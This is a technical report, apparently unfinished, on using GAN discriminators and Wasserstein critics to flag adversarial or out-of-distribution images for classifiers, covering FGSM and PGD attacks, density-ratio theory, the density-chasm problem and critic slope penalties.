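# Using GAN Discriminators and Critics to Detect Adversarial Inputs

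## Adversarial inputs, GANs and the idea of detection by density

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random noise into imitations of real data, such as photographs, and the discriminator outputs the probability that an input is real. Most people who train a GAN want the generator, but since 2018 several researchers have kept the discriminator and used it to screen the inputs of a separate model, usually an image classifier. An input that the discriminator rates as unlike real data is suspect because someone may have tampered with it or the classifier may never have trained on anything like it. Some researchers instead use a critic, the discriminator's counterpart in a variant called the Wasserstein GAN. A critic outputs an unbounded number instead of a probability.

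Detection by density assumes that tampered images lie where the density of real images is low, meaning that the distribution of real images places little probability around them. A network that has learned to separate real images from imitations should then give tampered images low scores.

### Adversarial examples and how attackers make them

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Given an image $x$ with correct class $c^*$, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ such that the classifier's top choice for $x+\delta$ is no longer $c^*$, while $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. The second condition limits the change to each pixel to at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255 of the pixel range, a change people can barely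 see. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that a standard network classified 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but none of them under a strong set of attacks at this budget.

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It takes the loss $L$ that served to train the classifier, finds for each pixel the direction that raises it, and moves every pixel the full budget that way:

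$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights and $y$ for the correct label. The attack costs one gradient computation. It works because small changes add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the attack shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$, a quantity that grows with the number of pixels although no pixel moves by more than $\epsilon$.

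Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move in smaller steps of size $\alpha$. After each step it projects the image back into the set of allowed changes, written $\Pi$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right).$$

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard test. The attack started from a random point within the budget and, for the paper's hardest CIFAR-10 setting, took 20 steps of size 2 with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. A network that the team had trained to resist attack kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM but only 45.8% under 20-step PGD, so testing a defence only with FGSM will overstate its robustness.

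### The GAN game and its leftover network

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the generator $G$ to counterfeiters and the discriminator $D$ to the police. Both networks train on one objective, a sum of two terms that $D$ pushes up and $G$ pushes down.

The first term is the average of $\log D(x)$ over real examples $x$, which is high when $D$ gives them a probability near 1. The second is the average of $\log(1-D(G(z)))$ over imitations $G(z)$, which the generator makes from random noise $z$. It is high when $D$ gives the imitations a probability near 0. Training alternates between one or more gradient steps on $D$ and one on $G$. Early on, the imitations are so poor that $D$ gives them probabilities very close to 0, and the second term then gives $G$ almost no gradient, so $G$ often maximises $\log D(G(z))$ instead.

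GAN training does not produce a formula for the probability of an image. The generator defines a distribution only implicitly, through the images it produces from random noise. Without further machinery, a density-like number has to come from the discriminator, but *Generative Models* (2026) still describes it as routine to discard the discriminator once training converges and keep only the generator.

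*Discriminator Rejection Sampling* (2018) investigated whether the discarded discriminator weights contain useful information, and used them to improve the generator's output after training. The reasoning was partly that modeling a distribution may be harder than detecting errors in the model, so some of what the discriminator learns may never reach the generator. Detection applies the same information to inputs from outside the GAN.

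### What a detector has to separate, and how to measure it

An input can be wrong for a classifier even if nobody has tampered with it. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the training data, such as a photograph of a house number given to a network trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) set up the task of distinguishing OOD inputs from in-distribution ones and proposed the classifier's highest class probability as a first score. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, then treated detecting OOD and adversarial inputs as one problem. They fit a Gaussian distribution to each class in the classifier's internal features and scored an input by its distance from the nearest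 of these distributions.

Any such detector reduces an input to one number, its score, and flags the input if the score falls below a threshold. Here, a higher score always means that the input looks more like real data. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs that the detector flags, and it depends on the threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random input that should be flagged, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

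A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most OOD inputs at a low false positive rate. Lee and colleagues tested detectors on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with house numbers as the OOD inputs. The top-probability baseline had an AUROC of 0.899 but detected only 32% of the house numbers at a false positive rate of 5%. The full version of their method had an AUROC of 0.992 and detected 97% at the same false positive rate.

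Readers of the OOD literature also need to check which class a paper calls "positive". *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats in-distribution inputs as positive. Its headline figure, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is therefore a miss rate in this report's terms: the share of OOD inputs the detector fails to flag when it wrongly flags 5% of legitimate ones.

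### The argument for detection by density

Training rewards a classifier for separating classes but does not require it to learn where the data lie. Santhanam and Grnarova (2018), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN*, illustrate this with two clouds of points in the plane, centred at (3, 3) and (−3, −3). A classifier trained on them draws a line between the clouds and gives confident answers far from both, where it has never seen a point.

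Real image classifiers behave the same way on a larger scale. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and followed the gradient until a standard CIFAR-10 network assigned more than 90% confidence to a chosen class. The resulting images still looked like noise. By one measure of effective dimension, they spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), while natural images of a class spread over about 10.

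Real images lie near a thin region of input space called the data manifold. The off-manifold hypothesis is that adversarial changes push images off it. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) explain the reasoning in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. Moving an image carefully along the manifold can turn it into an image of something else, which changes its true label. An adversarial change leaves the true label alone, since people still see the same object, so it is not a meaningful change and must lead away from the manifold.

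They present this hypothesis as an intuition, and counting dimensions lends it some support. If the manifold has about 20 dimensions in a 3,072-dimensional space, a random direction has, on average, under 1% of its squared length along the manifold and the rest perpendicular to it. Attack directions are not random, so this argument makes the hypothesis plausible but doesn't prove it.

Recent evidence also suggests that adversarial inputs lie off the manifold of clean data, at least in the internal representations of newer models. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that map images and text into a shared vector space. It showed that, under stated assumptions about that space, an attacked input is on average further from a random clean input than its original is, and it used such distances to build working detectors. This result may not carry over to a GAN's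 discriminator, which usually works on pixels rather than a model's internal vectors. Salvatore and colleagues also note that some adversarial examples stay on the manifold, and that researchers have reached no consensus on why adversarial examples exist.

If attacked images leave the manifold, their estimated density should fall. Feinman and colleagues tried this with a kernel density estimate, which scores an input by how close it is to training examples of its predicted class. They measured closeness using the activations of the classifier's last hidden layer. As a few handwritten digits went through an iterated version of FGSM, the density under the true class fell step by step while the density under the wrong class rose.

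The rise complicates detection because a successful attack ends with the wrong predicted class. The method catches an image that has crossed the decision boundary but is still far from typical members of its new class, though it may miss one that has come close to them. The method therefore also uses the classifier's own uncertainty, and the two signals together reached an AUROC of 0.926 on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits.

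The remaining step is to get a density estimate from a GAN. Santhanam and Grnarova, who built the first detector on an unmodified discriminator, argue that the discriminator must give high scores around real data because its loss would rise otherwise. This does not imply that it gives low scores elsewhere. A discriminator is a classifier, so the opening step of the argument applies to it too. It learns a boundary between real images and the generator's imitations, and may well give high scores in regions where neither appeared. They concede this, and their plot of a discriminator trained on the two clouds shows it. Their case therefore also depends on common attacks not moving images into those high-scoring empty regions. The training objective does not guarantee this, so it has to be tested experimentally.

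### Early evidence from likelihoods

Before anyone tried a bare discriminator, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) tested detection by density in *PixelDefend*, using a model that computes likelihoods directly. Their model, a PixelCNN, predicts each pixel value from the ones before it, and multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the actual pixel values gives the probability of the whole image. They trained it only on clean CIFAR-10 images, with no information about the attacks or the classifier. Then they perturbed test images in five ways at a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale: random noise, FGSM, iterated FGSM, and two attacks that search for a very small sufficient change, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. Likelihood fell systematically under all five, most clearly where the perturbation was largest. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner images were harder to tell from clean ones.

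The paper's clearest results are for random noise. Song and colleagues express likelihood in bits per dimension, where a higher figure means a less probable image. Clean test images average 3.0, and 175 of 10,000 exceeded 4.5. With random noise added, 9,874 did. Over an image's 3,072 dimensions, the difference between 3.0 and 4.5 amounts to about 4,600 bits.

So an explicit density model can detect changes that people hardly notice. But the same noise only lowered the classifier's accuracy from 92.0% to 87.3%. Low likelihood shows that an image is unusual, not that it is an attack, so a detector built on it will also flag a good deal of harmless noise.

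This 2017 result was against attackers who were not trying to keep the likelihood high. Song and colleagues noted that other researchers had already bypassed several earlier detectors, including Feinman's. They also found that their model was good at detecting changes that lower an image's probability but poor at detecting changes that raise it.

### How far should the density fall?

A small calculation gives the size of the effect under ideal conditions. Scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, and suppose that every real image is a point on the manifold plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 0.05$ in each of $n = 3{,}072$ pixels. At a perpendicular distance $r$ from the manifold, the log-density is then a constant minus $r^2/2\sigma^2$. Let an attacker change every pixel by 8/255, about 0.031, in a pattern perpendicular to the manifold. On average the log-density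 falls by

$$\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{3072 \times (8/255)^2}{2 \times 0.05^2} \approx 605 \text{ nats},$$

a nat being the unit of log-probability under the natural logarithm. Legitimate images differ among themselves too, because each carries its own noise, and the standard deviation of their log-densities is $\sqrt{n/2} \approx 39$ nats. The attacked image therefore sits about fifteen standard deviations below a typical clean one, and no sensible threshold would miss it. The addition over thousands of pixels that makes FGSM effective also makes it conspicuous.

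The drop goes with the square of the change, however, so a more modest attacker does much better.

| Change in every pixel | Average drop in log-density | AUROC | Attacks caught at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 605 nats | above 0.999 | practically all |
| 4/255 | 151 nats | 0.995 | 98% |
| 2/255 | 38 nats | 0.75 | 25% |
| 1/255 | 9 nats | 0.57 | 8% |

At 2/255 the drop is about 38 nats, which is within the natural spread, and even a detector that uses the exact density misses three attacks in four. The thickness of the manifold matters just as much. Doubling $\sigma$ from 0.05 to 0.1 shrinks the drop at 8/255 from 605 nats to 151, while the natural spread stays at 39. The direction of the change doesn't matter as long as it is perpendicular to the manifold, so at $\sigma = 0.05$ a random pattern of size 8/255 also produces a drop of 605 nats. This agrees with the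 PixelCNN results on noise.

The calculation so far assumes that the detector knows the true density. A discriminator is only trained to reject one generator's samples, so we cannot conclude from this calculation that its output falls by 605 nats, or at all, when an image leaves the manifold.

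## What a standard discriminator's score measures

The probability that a standard discriminator outputs for an image depends on both the density of real images at that point and the density of generated images there. Density-based detection needs only the first, so anyone who reuses a discriminator has to know how the second affects the score.

### A ratio of two densities

Hold the generator fixed and let $p_g$ be the distribution of its imitations. Goodfellow and colleagues write the discriminator's objective as a single integral over images:

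$$V(D) = \int \big[\,p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1-D(x))\,\big]\,dx.$$

If the discriminator can take any value at any point, we can maximise the expression in brackets separately at each $x$. Write $a$ for $p_{\text{data}}(x)$, $b$ for $p_g(x)$ and $y$ for $D(x)$. The derivative of $a\log y + b\log(1-y)$ is $a/y - b/(1-y)$, which is zero at $y = a/(a+b)$. The expression is concave in $y$, so this is its maximum, and the optimal discriminator is

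$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}.$$

Training uses equal numbers of real and generated images, so $D^*(x)$ is the fraction of images near $x$ that are real. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes it as a local balance that is close to 1 where the data density dominates, close to 0 where the generator's density dominates, and 1/2 where the two are equal.

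The logit is the discriminator's output before it becomes a probability, $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$. At the optimum it is

$$\ell^*(x) = \log p_{\text{data}}(x) - \log p_g(x).$$

The logit increases with the probability, so both rank inputs the same way. Training with $\nu$ imitations per real image would lower the optimal logit by $\log\nu$ for every input, which doesn't change the ranking either.

*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) points out that adding $\log p_g$ to the logit would recover the log-density of the data, but a GAN's generator provides no formula for $p_g$. It compares the GAN with noise-contrastive estimation, which trains the same kind of classifier against noise whose density is known, so the data density can be solved for. A GAN uses the generator's samples instead of that noise, so its discriminator gives only the ratio of the data density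 to the generator's density.

One advantage of the ratio over a density is that any invertible re-encoding of the inputs leaves it unchanged, as Choi, Liao and Ermon (2021) prove in *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation*. For example, applying a brightness curve to every image multiplies both densities at an image by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. The factor can differ from image to image, so the way pixels encode brightness can affect a ranking by density but not a ranking by ratio.

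### One set of data, three generators

A one-dimensional example shows how much the discriminator's score depends on the generator. Let the real data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An input at $x=3$ is an outlier, since the real density there is 90 times lower than at $x=0$. We pair the same data with three generators, all centred on 0, and compute the optimal discriminator for each.

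| Generator's standard deviation | $D^*$ at $x=0$ | $D^*$ at $x=3$ | Logit | AUROC for outliers at $x=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (too wide) | 0.67 | 0.06 | $0.69 - 0.375x^2$ | 0.997 |
| 0.5 (too narrow) | 0.33 | 0.999997 | $-0.69 + 1.5x^2$ | 0.003 |
| 1 (perfect) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The wide generator puts many of its imitations in the tails, so the discriminator learns to associate the tails with imitations and gives the outlier a low score. The narrow generator almost never produces a 3, but real data occasionally do, so the discriminator scores a 3 as nearly certain to be real, higher than almost every legitimate input. With the perfect generator, every input gets the same score.

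Suppose we set each threshold to flag 5% of real inputs. The detector from the wide generator correctly flags inputs more than 1.96 from zero. The detector from the narrow generator flags inputs within 0.063 of zero, which are the most typical, and lets everything else through.

All three discriminators are optimal, but the one left by the perfect generator is useless for detection, so a better generator can make a worse detector. For a generator with standard deviation $s$, the logit at 0 exceeds the logit at 3 by $4.5(1-1/s^2)$, which is 3.4 nats at $s=2$ and 0.8 at $s=1.1$. As long as $s$ is above 1 and the discriminator is exactly optimal, it ranks the inputs correctly and the AUROC stays at 0.997. But a trained network's output contains errors, which are much more likely to change the ranking when the margin is 0.8 nats than when it is 3.4. At $s=0.9$ the margin is −1.1 and the detector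 ranks the inputs in the wrong order, although samples from generators with $s=0.9$ and $s=1.1$ would look about equally good to a person.

The same arithmetic applies to images. In the earlier calculation with idealised images, whose pixel noise had standard deviation 0.05, an attack of 8/255 per pixel lowered the log-density of real images by 605 nats. What the logit does depends on how tightly the generator's imitations cluster around the data manifold:

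- If their noise has standard deviation 0.1, their log-density falls by 151 nats and the logit falls by 454.
- If it is 0.05, as in the real images, both densities fall equally and the logit doesn't move.
- If it is 0.025, their log-density falls by 2,419 nats and the logit *rises* by 1,814. The attack makes the image look more real.

In the extreme version of the last case, the generator's images contain no independent pixel noise. They lie on a surface of zero thickness, and the optimal discriminator outputs 1 almost everywhere off that surface, including on attacked images.

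A real generator is probably too wide in some directions and too narrow in others. Dai and Du expect generators to be too narrow because the original GAN objective does not reward them for spreading their samples out. Against a fixed discriminator, the best generator produces only the single highest-scoring image, which Dai and Du count as one source of mode collapse, the tendency of GANs to cover only some kinds of data. But generators also make visible mistakes, such as blurred or garbled objects, and these samples lie outside the data. If a generator has both faults, the score falls when an input moves the way the generator tends to err and rises when it moves in a direction the generator covers too thinly. An attacker's perturbation could therefore lower the score or raise it.

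### How close training comes to the optimum

The constant score is what GAN training aims for. Goodfellow and colleagues substitute $D^*$ back into the objective and obtain

$$V(D^*) = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_g).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two distributions differ, from 0 when they are identical to $\log 2$ when they do not overlap. The generator is trained to bring it to 0. If the JSD reaches 0, $p_g = p_{\text{data}}$ and $D^* = 1/2$ everywhere.

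*Calibrating Energy-Based Generative Adversarial Networks* (Dai, Almahairi and colleagues, 2017) explains why a generator trained only on the discriminator's signal can stay matched to the data only if the discriminator gives every image the same score. If some images scored higher, the discriminator's gradient would push the generator towards them and away from the match. To let scores differ, the paper adds a second training signal that cancels the discriminator's. Ordinary GAN training has no such signal.

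Someone building a detector can reply that real GAN generators never match the data distribution, and the evidence supports this. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) trained a convolutional GAN for 1, 10 and 25 epochs. Each time, they froze the generator and trained a discriminator from scratch against it. If the generator had matched the data distribution, no discriminator could have done better than chance on fresh samples. Instead, the discriminator's error fell towards 0 within a few iterations, and its accuracy sometimes reached 100% in fewer than 50 iterations. This was true even for the generator trained for 25 epochs, whose samples they judged remarkably good.

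So a constant score of 1/2 is unlikely in practice, but little more follows from the generator being imperfect. If the generator's distribution is too narrow, the score rises as inputs become less typical of the real data, when it should fall.

The experiment also raises doubt about whether the discriminator left over from GAN training, a different network from the fresh one, is near its optimum. Goodfellow and colleagues took one discriminator step for each generator step, because training the discriminator to completion every time would take too much computation and would overfit a finite dataset. They argue that the discriminator stays near its optimum as long as the generator changes slowly. But Arjovsky and Bottou prove that, when a perfect discriminator exists, the generator's gradient under the original loss shrinks to zero as the discriminator approaches it. If the generator is still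 learning from that loss, its discriminator is probably some way from optimal. The density-ratio formula describes the optimum that the discriminator was trained toward, but its actual score also depends on when training stopped.

### Where there are no samples

The derivation maximised $a\log y + b\log(1-y)$ at each point. Where the data and the generator both have zero density, $a=b=0$ and the expression is zero whatever $y$ is. Goodfellow and colleagues note in their proof that the discriminator need not be defined there. A network still outputs a number at such points, but its architecture, its starting weights and its training on other regions determine that number.

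This is the formal version of the gap that Santhanam and Grnarova conceded, and later work on density ratios confirms it for classifiers in general. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (Srivastava, Han and colleagues, 2023) proves that a classifier trained on several distributions recovers the ratio between any two of them wherever the training mixture has positive density. The result does not cover inputs outside that region. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ratio estimation across the sciences, warns that the training objective remains well defined when an input falls outside the data, so nothing indicates that the model is extrapolating. The survey adds that missing coverage is commonly misdiagnosed as high variance. Clipping extreme values stabilizes the estimates but cannot add information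 that the samples lack.

Attacked images may well lie in such a region. By the same idealised calculation, an image attacked at 8/255 is so improbable that no realistic training set of clean images contains anything like it. The discriminator can therefore learn about that part of the space only if the generator produces similar images during training. If the generator makes smooth, slightly wrong objects instead, the discriminator is never trained on sharp photographs with faint noise-like patterns.

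The log loss is informative wherever at least one of the two distributions has samples. A distribution's support is the set of points where it places probability. *Adversarial Support Alignment* (2022) proves that the optimal discriminator reveals where the two supports differ, provided the ratio of their densities is bounded where they overlap. The same holds for the discriminator's logit, but not always for a Wasserstein critic. A detector benefits from this if the generator's samples surround the real data on all sides, which ordinary GAN training doesn't bring about.

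### The density chasm

The score can also be wrong on inputs that resemble the training samples if the real images and the imitations are too easy to tell apart. A classifier can then separate the two distributions almost perfectly while estimating their density ratio poorly. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) named this the density-chasm problem. The paper measures the gap between distributions $p$ and $q$ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(p/q)$ over samples from $p$. In its experiments, estimates became unreliable once this divergence exceeded roughly 20 nats.

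A discriminator can be highly accurate and still estimate the density ratio badly, because the log loss is nearly flat once an image is classified correctly with high confidence. A real image with a logit of 10 contributes $\log(1+e^{-10})$, about 0.000045, to the loss, so raising the logit to 20 can reduce the loss by no more than that. But a logit of 10 corresponds to a density ratio of 22,000, and a logit of 20 to one of 485 million.

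Choi and colleagues work through a simple case in which real data follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation 1, and imitations follow the same distribution with mean $-m$. The true logit is $2mx$, which is linear in $x$, so logistic regression is the right model. The fitted slope is finite only if some samples fall on the wrong side, meaning real points below zero or imitations above it. Otherwise, a steeper slope always lowers the loss, and the fitted slope grows for as long as training continues. The probability that all $n$ real samples are positive is at least $1 - n\,e^{-m^2/2}$, so the number of samples needed to get some on the wrong side grows exponentially in $m^2$.

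Putting numbers to their example shows where the trouble begins.

| $m$ | KL divergence | Accuracy of the best classifier | Real samples on the wrong side, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 nats | 97.7% | 228 |
| 3 | 18 nats | 99.87% | 13 |
| 4 | 32 nats | 99.997% | 0.3 |
| 5 | 50 nats | 99.99997% | 0.003 |

With 10,000 samples of each kind, the informative samples run out somewhere between 18 and 32 nats, which fits the rough limit of 20. At 50 nats, we would need about 35 million real samples to expect ten on the wrong side.

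Rhodes and colleagues show that having too few samples is enough to cause the failure. They compared a Gaussian with standard deviation one millionth to one with standard deviation 1. The classifier had the correct form and a single parameter, which they found by grid search, so the error didn't come from a wrong model or faulty optimisation. With 10,000 samples the estimate was still far off, and over the range they tested, each fixed improvement in accuracy required multiplying the number of samples. The KL divergence in this example is only about 13 nats, so the estimate can fail even when the divergence is below 20 nats.

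Theoretical results support this. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that if a method uses $N$ samples of $q$ to compute a high-confidence lower bound on the KL divergence from $p$ to $q$, and the bound is valid for all distributions, it will almost never be above $\ln N$. This holds even if the method has complete knowledge of $p$. The proof replaces $q$ with a mixture that contains a $1/N$ share of $p$. The divergence from $p$ to the mixture is at most $\ln N$, but there is at least a one-in-four chance that $N$ samples from the mixture include none from $p$, which makes them indistinguishable from samples of $q$. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives a version for $n$ samples from each distribution. The limit is 10.8 nats for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and as many generated images,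 and would be 20.7 nats for a billion of each.

These theorems limit what the samples can guarantee about an average, but a particular network could still estimate a large ratio well if its architecture happens to suit the data. A single classifier did poorly, though, when Rhodes and colleagues tested one on images of handwritten digits. They trained it to separate the digits from samples of a fitted Gaussian, then used its ratio to correct the Gaussian into a better density model. The Gaussian alone needed 2.01 bits per dimension, and the corrected model needed between 1.96 and 2.01, depending on how they measured it. A chain of classifiers across intermediate distributions reduced this to between 1.35 and 1.39. The chain improved on the Gaussian by roughly 360 nats per image, nearly all of which the single classifier had missed. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) still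 treats the chasm as a standard obstacle for direct estimators and uses a path of intermediate distributions to get round it.

A detector doesn't need an accurate ratio as long as it ranks inputs in the right order. In the table's example, a slope that is too steep leaves the order unchanged, but this stops being true with more than one feature. Suppose the imitations have a faint checkerboard texture that real images lack, and also differ slightly from real images in shape. The texture alone lets the discriminator reach a probability of 0.9999 on real images. Each real image then contributes a ten-thousandth of its full weight to the gradient, and the discriminator learns very little more about shape. An attack that doesn't add the texture would therefore hardly change the score. Dai and Du point out that in noise-contrastive estimation, the classifier succeeds without learning much about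 the data if the noise is easy to distinguish from the data.

The order can be wrong even in one dimension. Srivastava and colleagues trained a classifier on a narrow distribution centred at −1 and a wider one centred at 1. It separated them easily but completely failed to estimate the density ratio. The wider distribution has the higher density far out on both sides, so if the narrow one is the real data, a point far to the left counts as an imitation under the true ratio. A classifier that has only learned to cut between the two groups would mark that point as real.

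*Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) reports that, even for two one-dimensional Gaussians, the estimated density ratio can fall far below its true value where the second density is close to zero. The paper instead divides the first density by the average of the two, which keeps the result below 2. This ratio equals $2D^*$, so using it amounts to using the discriminator's probability instead of its logit. The probability is easier to estimate because it compresses all large ratios into a narrow range, but this largely removes the differences among them.

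Chen and colleagues advise treating a learned score as a ratio only after separate calibration checks. One check is that the average of $e^{\ell(x)}$ over the generator's samples should be 1, because $\int p_g \cdot (p_{\text{data}}/p_g)\,dx = 1$ whenever the generator covers the data. An average far from 1 suggests that the logit is not a log-ratio, or that the samples are missing the rare points that dominate the average. An average near 1 is weaker evidence that the logit is a log-ratio, and it doesn't test the logit on inputs unlike anything the generator makes.

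### Perfect discriminators

Arjovsky and Bottou's best-known result concerns how little the sets of generated and real images overlap. A generator usually starts from far fewer random numbers than an image has pixel values, perhaps 100 against 3,072. They prove that a network made of standard layers maps these numbers into a set of at most 100 dimensions, which has zero volume in the space of all possible images. By most accounts, the data manifold is similarly low-dimensional. Two such sets almost never coincide over any stretch. Like two curves drawn at random in space, they either miss each other or cross in a negligibly small set.

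Under these conditions, some discriminator separates real images from imitations with 100% accuracy, and its gradient is zero almost everywhere on both sets. The KL divergence is infinite in both directions and the JSD is at its maximum of $\log 2$, however close together the two sets are. The ideal logit, which is the log of the ratio, is plus infinity on every real image and minus infinity on every imitation. Because it is the same for every real image, it contains no information about which real images are typical.

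*Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) shows that perfect discrimination is also inevitable, without any assumption about manifolds, when finite samples replace the true distributions. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) adds that, with probability 1, a set of real images and a set of generated images have no member in common, even if the generator is perfect. The optimal discriminator on these samples therefore outputs 1 for every real image and 0 for every generated one, whereas the theoretical optimum for a perfect generator is 1/2 everywhere. Training pushes the network towards outputs of 1 and 0, however large the sets are. A detector can therefore score real images from the training set higher than new real images because the network has memorised them.

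The proof for two sets that do not touch also shows that the loss does not determine how a discriminator scores attacks. Let $\delta$ be the smallest distance between the real images and the imitations. Arjovsky and Bottou construct a discriminator that outputs 1 at every point within $\delta/3$ of a real image and 0 at every point within $\delta/3$ of an imitation. It reaches the best possible value of the objective, but any attack that moves a real image by less than $\delta/3$ leaves its score at exactly 1. Another discriminator could reach the same value by outputting 1 on the real images and dropping steeply towards 0 as soon as an input leaves them, which would catch the same attacks. Which one training produces therefore depends on the network's architecture, any penalty on its gradients and when training stops.

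## What a Wasserstein critic and other GAN losses measure

When real and generated images do not overlap, the standard discriminator's best loss is the same whether the two sets are close together or far apart. The Wasserstein GAN's loss depends on that distance, which makes the generator easier to train, and its critic scores images on a scale of distance instead of log-odds. For detection, though, the critic's score still depends on the generator, and it follows density even less closely than the standard discriminator's density ratio does.

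### The cost of moving probability

The Wasserstein-1 distance is the least work it takes to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels:

$$W(p_{\text{data}}, p_g) = \inf_{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\,\|x-y\|.$$

Each $\gamma$ is a transport plan, which matches all the probability mass at real points $x$ to the mass at generated points $y$. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) compares the Wasserstein distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence on two parallel line segments a distance $\theta$ apart. The divergence is $\log 2$ for every $\theta$ except zero, whereas the Wasserstein distance is $|\theta|$, so it shrinks steadily as the segments move closer.

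Searching over all transport plans is intractable for images. A duality theorem replaces the search over plans with a search over scoring functions $f$:

$$W(p_{\text{data}}, p_g) = \sup_{\|f\|_L \le 1}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}[f(x)].$$

The critic is a neural network that approximates the best $f$. The condition $\|f\|_L \le 1$ means $f$ is 1-Lipschitz, so $|f(x)-f(y)| \le \|x-y\|$ for every pair of inputs, and the score can't change by more than one unit per unit of distance. Without such a limit there would be no best critic, since multiplying any useful $f$ by ten would make the gap between the two averages ten times larger. A limit of $K$ instead of 1 multiplies the optimal critic by $K$ but doesn't change how it ranks inputs.

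### Enforcing the slope limit

Arjovsky and colleagues enforced the limit by weight clipping, which forces every weight of the critic back into a small range, by default −0.01 to 0.01, after each gradient step. Bounded weights guarantee a maximum slope $K$ that depends on the architecture. They called clipping a "clearly terrible way" to enforce the limit, because a wide range makes the critic slow to train and a narrow one can make its gradients vanish.

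Clipping also distorts the score. Petzka, Fischer and Lukovnikov (2017), in *On the Regularization of Wasserstein GANs*, prove that a clipped network with standard ReLU units reaches its maximum slope only if every weight after the first layer equals the upper limit and the first layer is almost as uniform. Hardly any functions meet this condition, so the network can almost never represent the optimal critic.

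Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, replaced clipping with a gradient penalty. Their critic minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_g}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\big[(\|\nabla f(\hat{x})\|_2 - 1)^2\big],$$

with $\lambda = 10$. Each $\hat{x}$ is a random point on the straight line between a random real image and a random generated one. The reason for pushing the slope towards exactly 1 is that an optimal, differentiable critic has slope 1 along the lines joining points that the best transport plan matches. They also removed batch normalisation from the critic, since it makes the output for one image depend on the rest of the batch.

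Petzka and his co-authors objected to the original penalty because training pairs real and generated images at random instead of by the best plan, and because an optimal critic can have kinks where its slope is undefined. They proposed penalising only slopes above 1. On points from a two-dimensional spiral, the original penalty with $\lambda = 10$ failed to produce a good critic, while theirs produced one within a few iterations at the same $\lambda$. *Gradient penalty from a maximum margin perspective* (2019) repeats both objections and concludes that the original penalty does not necessarily estimate the Wasserstein distance. *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems* (2025) cites later work suggesting that Wasserstein GANs may work well in practice for reasons other than approximating that distance.

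These penalties also pose a problem for detectors because they act only at points between real and generated images, so nothing directly limits the critic's slope around inputs elsewhere.

### A potential, and a shifted Gaussian

At the optimum, every real point $x$ and generated point $y$ that the best plan matches satisfy

$$f^*(x) - f^*(y) = \|x-y\|.$$

The score therefore drops by one unit for every unit of distance that probability moves from the data to the generator's samples. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the critic as a potential, not an estimate of the probability that an input is real. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* notes that only differences in critic values matter. Adding 100 to every score leaves the difference between the average scores of real and generated samples unchanged, so a score of zero has no special meaning and a threshold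 set for one critic is no use for another.

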